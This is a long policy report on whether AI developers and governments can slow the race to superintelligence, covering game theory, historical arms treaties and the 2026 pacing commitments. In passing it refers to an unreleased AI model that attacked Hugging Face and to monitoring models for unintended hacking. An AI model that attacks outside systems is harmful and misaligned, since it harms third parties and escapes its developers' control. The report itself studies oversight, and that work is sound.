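
China's State Council said in 2017 that it wanted the country to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, that China should "face up to the gap" in AI and "firmly seize the initiative". Chhabra quoted these remarks to the Senate as evidence that China wants to overtake the United States. According to the official Chinese summary of the speech, Xi also stressed practical applications and called for AI that is safe, reliable and controllable.

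Neither statement mentions a sprint to superintelligence. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mainly about using AI, and aims for more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says that people linked to the United States have constructed and promoted nearly all of the story that China is in such a race.

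Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that artificial superintelligence was the ultimate goal. China may also be holding back because it lacks the chips to race. Chhabra told senators that the best American chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that American production was probably around 100 times as large. His employer, Anthropic, profits from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, but there is little doubt that China is short of chips. While the shortage lasts, it is hard to tell whether China would race if it could.

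China has stricter rules than the United States on what AI companies may offer the public. Under measures in force since August 2023, providers of generative AI services that could sway public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Their content must uphold "core socialist values". But the measures exempt systems that companies do not offer to the Chinese public, so they would not cover a Chinese equivalent of the unreleased model that attacked Hugging Face. They also do not limit the speed of development.

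American officials thus face a version of Groves's problem, since they see no Chinese sprint but cannot prove there is none. Their response could make one more likely. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race takes hold, as in Jervis's spiral.

### Failures that need no rival

Lawmaking would be slow even if no other country were developing AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei points out that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI can change beyond recognition in that time. If a dangerous capability doubled every six months, it would grow 64-fold during the three years it might take to pass a law. But legislators who act early risk regulating the wrong thing. Amodei says Anthropic did not propose binding rules in 2023 and 2024 because nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them. It supported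 transparency laws instead, and in June 2026 proposed mandatory testing by outsiders, with government power to block dangerous models.

Governments also depend on the companies for expertise. The developers have the unreleased models and the test results, and they employ many of the people who understand them. Governments had a similar problem with missile defence, where they often hired assessors from firms that could win contracts if the threat looked large. The US administration made its own shortage of expertise worse in early 2025, when its drive to cut staff targeted recent recruits. According to reporting that Rendall and colleagues cite, these included most federal employees working on AI.

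Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. It can happen without bribery, because officials who rely on companies for information, and may later work for them, can slowly adopt their outlook. Amodei wants AI rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration. That agency had let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, two of which crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The agency is still a sensible model because air travel is extremely safe, but its record shows that a regulator with a good reputation can delegate too much.

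Companies can capture a regulator to get rules that hurt their competitors, as well as to avoid rules. For example, large developers can afford mandatory tests that would bankrupt a small one. Amodei has proposed that Washington exempt leading developers from some competition law so that they can coordinate. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, objects that commercially aligned companies should not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. But the race models support coordination among leading developers, so a government needs enough expertise of its own to tell a safety agreement from a cartel.

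The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why small groups with a lot at stake often defeat large ones. Suppose that a speed limit on AI development would cost each of five developers $10 billion but be worth $250 to each of 340 million Americans. The public would gain $85 billion and the companies would lose $50 billion. Each company would still spend heavily to stop the limit, while a citizen would have little reason to spend a day lobbying for it, because her effort would almost certainly not change the outcome. Future generations, who would lose the most from extinction, cannot lobby.

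Other parts of the economy also share the companies' interests. Martin notes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that AI investment may reach 2.5% of American output in 2027. AI shares fell after the September calls for a slowdown, so a politician who imposed one could face angry savers and a weaker economy before the next election. But the November results suggest that a large group can prevail over organised money once it starts paying attention.

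### The case that governments are acting reasonably

A defender of the American government could say that it understands the problem, but that limiting the pace of AI development only at American companies could give the lead to a one-party state that might use powerful AI for surveillance and coercion at home and abroad. Chhabra argues that the leading country will decide whether AI spreads democratic or authoritarian values. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would also let the United States give up some of that lead to work on safety at the critical moment.

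This view has historical support. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which disputes the argument, traces it to the political scientist A. F. K. Organski. He held that a clear imbalance of power keeps the peace because the stronger side has no need to fight and the weaker side is afraid to. If China is the aggressor in Jervis's contrast, restraint could invite the danger it is meant to avoid.

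Caution about government power is also reasonable, because an agency able to halt any frontier model could punish its critics or favour its friends. Amodei, who wants such an agency, also wants protections against political favouritism. He fears that governments could use AI for mass surveillance or for armies of drones that would obey unlawful orders. The sudden withdrawal of two of Anthropic's models gave opponents of broad powers an example to cite. A government might also wait because the risk estimates are unreliable and a bad early law could be hard to repeal.

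Rendall and colleagues answer the argument for seeking a lead by noting that at most one country can win, and it may not be the United States. An American monopoly could also help a dictator in the United States. A lead makes the world safer only if its holder uses it for safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration plans to do so. Amodei says that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. If uncontrolled AI would also kill the winner's citizens, a rival's victory is no longer clearly the worst outcome.

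These replies do not show that the United States should slow down alone, because a careful official could still fear China more than she fears AI. But that fear does not explain why a government would neglect cheap preparations that it would need even if it were determined to win, such as hiring experts, tracking whether China is racing, and learning how to pause a dangerous training run.

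## What would it take for rivals to slow down together?

For about 500 years, the villagers of Törbel in the Swiss Alps have shared their high pastures without ruining them, although any family could gain by grazing extra cows. Under a rule from 1517, no family may send more cows up the mountain in summer than it can feed through the winter. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom described Törbel in *Governing the Commons* (1990), alongside Spanish irrigation canals, Japanese village forests and several shared resources that their users had wrecked. She found that the people who depend on a resource sometimes prevent its ruin themselves, though many scholars had assumed that only a private owner or a government could.

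In the groups that lasted, everyone knew who was entitled to use the resource, the users had a say in the rules, and penalties started small and grew with each offence. It was often easy to check that people followed the rules. When farmers take turns using canal water, for example, the farmer who is waiting watches the one before him, because any extra water his neighbour takes leaves less for him.

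Like the villagers of Törbel, frontier developers are few and know one another. But new developers can join the race at any time, whereas outsiders cannot freely graze their cows in Törbel. The villagers also expect to be neighbours for generations, while a company that thinks one contest will decide everything has less reason to worry about its reputation afterwards.

### How much trust a deal needs

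*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield wrote while working with OpenAI, lists five factors that make AI companies more likely to cooperate. Each corresponds to one quantity in the coordination game from the start of this report.

| Factor | What it means | Value in the game |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | A company thinks its rival will probably pace | *t*, the probability it gives to this |
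| Shared upside | Pacing together is worth a lot | 3 |
| Low exposure | Pacing alone costs little | 1 |
| Low advantage | Racing ahead of a pacing rival gains little | 2 |
| Shared downside | Racing together turns out badly | 2 |

A company that paces can expect 3 × *t* + 1 × (1 − *t*), or 1 + 2*t*. A company that races gets 2 whatever its rival does. Pacing is therefore better if *t* is above 50%.

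A company needs less trust if another factor improves. If pacing alone were worth 1.5 instead of 1, perhaps because governments bought more from careful developers, a company would pace if it thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that its rival would too. But if racing ahead is worth 4, as in the prisoner's dilemma, racing brings 2 + 2*t*, which is always more than the 1 + 2*t* from pacing. Even a company that fully trusted its rival would then race, so somebody has to make cheating less profitable. A penalty of 2 for racing ahead would turn the dilemma back into the coordination game.

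### Treaties with nobody to enforce them

No court can reliably make countries pay such a penalty. The economist Scott Barrett, who later ran the threshold experiments with Dannenberg, argued in the 1990s that a treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

Suppose 20 identical countries can each cut their pollution at a cost of $10 billion, and every cut is worth $4 billion to each of the 20. Two countries acting in their joint interest would not cut, because each $10 billion cut brings the pair only $8 billion. Three would, because each cut brings them $12 billion. If one of the three leaves, the other two stop cutting and it loses the benefit of their cuts, so all three stay. A fourth member would leave, because the other three would keep cutting without it. The table compares this with a case in which each cut is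 worth only $0.6 billion to each country.

| | Cut worth $4 billion to each country | Cut worth $0.6 billion to each country |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the stable treaty | 3 | 17 |
| What each member gains | $2 billion | $0.2 billion |
| What each country would gain if all 20 joined | $70 billion | $2 billion |

Barrett concluded that treaties of this kind attract many members mainly when they achieve little. AI has far fewer frontier developers than the world has polluting countries, which makes broad participation easier to secure. However, a developer outside an AI pact can not only benefit from the members' restraint, as a country outside a pollution treaty does, but also take their customers and cause the disaster they are trying to prevent.

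Barrett thought negotiators could escape this trap by designing a treaty that changes what members and outsiders gain. His main example was the Montreal Protocol.

### Three attempts at restraint

In 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. Unusually, the leading producer, the United States, had good reason to act alone. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits even if no other country joined, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The treaty also banned members from trading CFCs with outsiders, so staying out became less attractive with each country that joined. Richer members later paid developing countries' extra costs, and every member of the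 United Nations has now ratified the treaty.

Scientists can check from outside a country whether it is complying with the Montreal Protocol, because CFCs mix into the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries had reported that production had ended. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China, where some foam makers were using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal substitutes. Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions soon fell.

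The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling germ weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects another can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soviet leaders signed the treaty and soon began a huge secret programme, partly inside a supposedly civilian drug organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths officials blamed on bad meat. The West learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Soviet officials seem to have believed the Americans were cheating too, although President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969.

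Negotiators spent much of the 1990s drafting an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the system in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and expose the trade secrets of honest drug companies. AI companies now raise the same objection about trade secrets against outside evaluators.

The Baruch Plan was never adopted, so its safeguards against cheating were never tested. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority should own or control the world's uranium mines and all dangerous nuclear plants. The scientists behind the idea thought inspection alone would be too weak, because a plant that makes fuel for reactors can also make material for bombs. If the authority alone could run such plants, any other plant would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to guess its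 owner's intentions.

Under the plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto over punishments. Stalin was already building a bomb, and the plan would have kept his country in the weaker position. American leaders would not disarm on a promise alone. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

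| | What others could verify | Who gained by cheating | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Production reports, and CFCs in the air | Smugglers and some foam makers | Wide compliance, with cheating that scientists detected |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Almost nothing | A military that kept a weapon its rival had given up | A secret Soviet programme that lasted for decades |
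| Baruch Plan | Nearly everything, once the system was running | Whichever side kept its bombs or plants during the changeover | No agreement, and an arms race |

Countries have since had more success when they limited only what they could detect. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 outlawed nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where rivals could detect them from a distance. It left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections.

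These are three of many cases, and each differs from AI in important ways. CFCs were a small part of the economy and had substitutes, whereas investors have bet trillions of dollars on AI. Still, the cases fit the theory well. A deal to pace AI is more likely to last if outsiders can detect racing soon after it starts, if a developer gains little by racing alone, if every developer that could cause a disaster has joined, and if nobody has to slow down before the others.

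### What the companies agreed to in 2026

Between July and November, people at the leading developers took five steps towards pacing.

| Date | Step | Who promised what | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter by employees | No company promised anything | Nothing to check |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei's essay | Anthropic, then OpenAI, to admit outside evaluators | The evaluators, as far as the companies let them |
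| 29 September | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Six companies, to set up controls and audits | Each company's own auditor and board |
| 22 November | Jakub Pachocki's proposal for common limits | Nobody yet | Undecided |
| 30 November | Anthropic's delay | Anthropic, to hold back one training stage until January | Anthropic |

The signatories of the July letter acknowledged that no company could realistically slow down alone. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A week later, Representative Gottheimer, a Democrat, backed the letter and called for mandatory rules (*Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI slowed some of their training that summer because of the security incidents, but Steven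 Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

Amodei's September essay set out three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of employees, who would check safety practices and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) adds that the evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on speed, with help from their governments. Third, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian states.

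Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote within an hour that "Dario is right". Altman and Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay the same day (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Of the three, only Altman made a specific promise, to admit evaluators too. Hassabis wrote that "the details need working through".

The evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data at the company's invitation and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anyone enforcing a speed limit would need this kind of measurement. But Mowshowitz writes that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect.

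Under the Accord, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. At each company, an internal team and an outside auditor both check that the monitoring works, and a board committee makes sure the company fixes any problems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. According to the text quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

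Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the Accord "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks welcomed it as the companies "accepting responsibility". Good audits could reveal the sort of muddle that preceded the Hugging Face attack but, as Gan argues, would do little about the race itself. The auditors also lack a common standard. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) found in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that companies define dangerous capability so differently that outsiders struggle to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold or to compare companies' rules.

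### A yardstick for limits

In November, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a common yardstick based on perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). OpenAI tracks the logarithm of perplexity. If that is the natural logarithm, as is usual, a score of *L* means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of e<sup>−*L*</sup>. The scores below come from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

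| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | What OpenAI reports at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 holds a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 reasons usefully step by step |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model produces groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | New abilities, which OpenAI expects but cannot name |

Pachocki wants developers to promise not to go below an agreed score until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the software that reads models' written reasoning. A definite limit would help, because cooperation collapsed in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments when players did not know where the danger began. But the agreed limit would only be a guess at that point. If scores below 0.75 were already dangerous, developers could all respect a limit of 0.70 and still cause a disaster.

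According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Pachocki admits that companies test their models on different texts and that the perplexity score ignores improvements made after pretraining. An outside evaluator could fix the first problem by running every company's model on the same secret text and measuring errors per character. The second problem is large and harder to fix. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025.

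Altman backed the plan and linked it to the Accord, whose signatories had agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. IBTimes' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that it is still unclear what the milestone would be and who would verify it. Publishing the scores put OpenAI at some disadvantage by showing rivals where it stands. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield would count that as exposure that OpenAI accepted before anyone had promised to match it.

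### How much time six weeks buys

Of the five steps, only Anthropic's delay involved a company slowing its own work on capabilities in the name of pacing. The company put off pretraining its next model from November to January to improve alignment and to protect its model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to research more capable ones. It is moving more than 100 additional staff to safety projects and has fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its systems, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

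Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a company that delays one stage of training loses less than six weeks of progress, because its researchers keep working with the models they already have. The AI Futures Project, whose takeoff scenario Gan borrowed, put the measures into its own model of AI progress. The table combines those results, from Lifland, with results from Gould and Bostock (2026), who used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. All the figures depend on the model's assumptions.

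| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months, for waits of 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

The group estimates that the six-week delay, by contrast, pushes dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks this figure is slightly too low. A wait repeated for each generation of models delays those capabilities more. But even the 60-day version falls well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk.

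The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to slowing down to 50 km/h. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström raises the slower speed to 85 km/h. He supposes that the dangerous point is six model generations away, so six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days of delay, even if all other research stopped during each wait.

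Outsiders have no way to confirm the delay. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might simply have had no pretraining to do at that point in its normal cycle. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* similarly complains that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when training starts. It still accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic mentioned one of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

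The best feature of the 2026 attempt, compared with the older cases, is its evaluators, who could do for AI what monitoring stations did for CFCs. Its greatest weakness is that developers still benefit from racing. No signatory to the Accord loses anything by going faster than the others, and no Chinese developer signed. Because each step so far has been small, the attempt has avoided Baruch's mistake of asking one side to give up its position first, but it has also changed little.

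### What each remedy would fix

Amodei's November essay calls for laws that would make several of these voluntary measures mandatory. Others have proposed caps on computing power and changes to competition law.

| Remedy | What it would help with | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Hidden progress, distrust, and warnings that never reach the people in charge | The rewards for racing |
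| A wait of 60 to 90 days | A contest that speeds up as AI builds AI | Research with older models, and rivals abroad |
| Licensing, with power to block models | Danger to people outside the companies, and one developer's misplaced optimism | Capture of the regulator, political favouritism, and rivals abroad |
| Liability for harm | Carelessness that causes moderate damage | Disasters too large for any company to pay for |
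| Monitoring of computing power | Distrust between countries | Better algorithms, which need less computing power |
| Antitrust clearance | Companies' fear of prosecution if they agree to slow down | Whether they want to agree |

An embedded evaluator can tell a rival that a company is keeping to an agreed pace, but the rivals must first agree on one. Evaluators also need a way to act on what they see. Banking supervisors can report to an authority with legal powers, whereas METR and similar groups depend on the company's goodwill even for access. Amodei wants the law to require that access. Legislators would also have to decide what evaluators may publish. Otherwise, companies will cite trade secrets as a reason to show them less, as drug makers might have done under the biological weapons protocol.

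The waiting period comes closest to a speed limit. During the wait, nobody could use "a frontier AI model with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future ones, and an agency could lengthen it. Because the wait applies only to "significantly" more capable models, a company could avoid it by releasing a series of improvements, each too small to trigger it. The company could also describe capability research as safety work, which Anthropic exempts from its own 14-day rule. Evaluators with access to the company's records could catch some of this, so the two remedies work better together.

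Under a licensing system, government agencies or testers they approve would examine models, and the government could block risky ones even if a company planned to use them only internally. That would cover models like the one that attacked Hugging Face. Officials would have to make disputed judgements because nobody can yet measure the risk well. Lifland accepts this but still prefers licensing to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own profits. Legislators could also make licensing conditional on future events. The think tank IFP finds the term "pacing" too vague. It would specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous and encourage companies that cross a threshold to move resources to other work.

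Liability makes a company pay for harm that others would otherwise bear, but only up to what the company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $200 billion, but the developer can expect to pay at most 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. Liability therefore gives it reason to count only a twentieth of the expected damage, and no reason to count the risk of extinction, since nobody would be left to sue. Amodei wants to keep existing liability alongside new rules, so that a company could not escape a lawsuit by showing that it had completed the required paperwork. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own.

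Governments could monitor computing power more easily than research, because training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few firms make, and data centres that satellites can see. Under an international agreement, countries could cap the computing used to train any one model, register chips and inspect the buildings that house them. A large unregistered data centre would then be a violation in itself, like an unauthorised nuclear plant under the Baruch Plan. This is probably the best available way for Washington and Beijing to check on each other. However, researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips, so a fixed cap would slow progress less each year unless governments kept lowering it. Lifland favours a cap on the computing power that companies spend on AI research, which would also slow the search for those better methods.

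American competition law makes companies nervous about agreeing to any limit. In 1969 the government accused carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled the case. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' claim that they had to ban competitive bidding to keep buildings safe, holding that companies cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. AI developers that agreed to slow down to prevent a catastrophe might be making the same argument. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes real concern inside the companies about antitrust scrutiny, and Anthropic has asked regulators what is permissible. Altman says OpenAI does not need an antitrust exemption before it addresses safety, and he is right about sharing test results or letting in outside evaluators. A joint limit on speed is harder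 to defend, but Congress could settle the matter by writing the limit into law.

No single remedy meets all the theory's requirements, so a plausible plan would combine evaluators to detect racing, a legal waiting period to slow it, and the power to block models as punishment. Chip monitoring could extend the arrangement to countries that do not trust each other's evaluators. Congress and the president could enact the American part on their own, but the rest would need China's agreement.

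### Do such rules protect the leaders?

After Amodei's September essay, Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they refused, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". The suspicion is reasonable, but different rules would favour different companies. Mandatory testing of every model would hurt small developers most. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would hurt the leader most, because followers could keep using their own models while the leader waited. If the leading companies lobby for the waiting period as hard as they lobby for tests and an antitrust exemption, regulatory capture becomes a less convincing explanation of their motives. Congress can also limit the risk of capture by applying the rules only above a high threshold of computing power or capability.

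### Is it a sales pitch?

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, 11 days before Amodei announced the delay, and rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches notes that the products investors were waiting for had arrived on schedule. A major index added the shares that day and index funds had to buy them, so the rise doesn't show that the market rewarded caution. Altman, by contrast, postponed OpenAI's listing until 2027, citing safety, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). That looks like a real sacrifice, although Basu reports that OpenAI was still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

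A company can announce a slowdown to impress investors and still carry it out. Its rivals need to know whether it has, and the sceptics are right that an announcement alone doesn't show this. Anthropic could answer them by letting its evaluators confirm when it planned to begin pretraining and when it did. If investors do reward visible caution, a company loses less by slowing down alone than race models assume, and rivals need less trust in each other to try it.

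Scientists have paused research together before. In 1974 biologists suspended some of their own experiments with recombinant DNA, and the next year they agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts those biologists with AI companies, which are in a gold rush. The biologists had careers and prizes at stake, but not billions of dollars from outside investors.

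### Would China take the lead?

Amodei accepts that this limits what democracies can do alone. He writes that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead, which he puts at rarely more than six to 12 months. A 60-day waiting period would use up only part of a lead that size, if Gould and Bostock are right that it would cause a four-month delay. The many years that Lifland thinks necessary would be longer than the whole lead.

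Stolen weights could erase the lead overnight, though, so a company that slows down to improve its security may end up further ahead than one that races with poor security. Amodei also supports three bills on exports and chip security, which he hopes would slow China. Lifland would go further and pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing to China.

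The easiest agreements to reach with China may be the hardest to check. Amodei thinks the most feasible is a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. That would resemble the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which also banned something that few governments openly defended and nobody could inspect. He thinks a joint speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be much harder to achieve, and compares it to Cold War limits on missiles. Satellites could help check those limits by counting missile silos, but they can't show how much of a company's research its models are doing. Counting chips would be more like counting silos.

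### Lost benefits

Slower AI would also mean later medicines and less growth. IFP warns that governments should not slow progress lightly, and Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have been pointless because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones they had. He says a pause would be useful now because today's models are worth studying.

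By the earlier calculation, a year's delay is worth it for people alive today if it cuts the extinction risk by roughly 0.8 percentage points. The four months in Gould and Bostock's estimate would be worth it even if they cut the risk by less than 0.3 points. Amodei, who puts the chance of a very bad outcome at 25%, could easily believe they would cut it by that much. A ten-year delay would need to cut the risk by about eight points, so the case for a long slowdown depends much more on how dangerous AI is and how well researchers would use the time.
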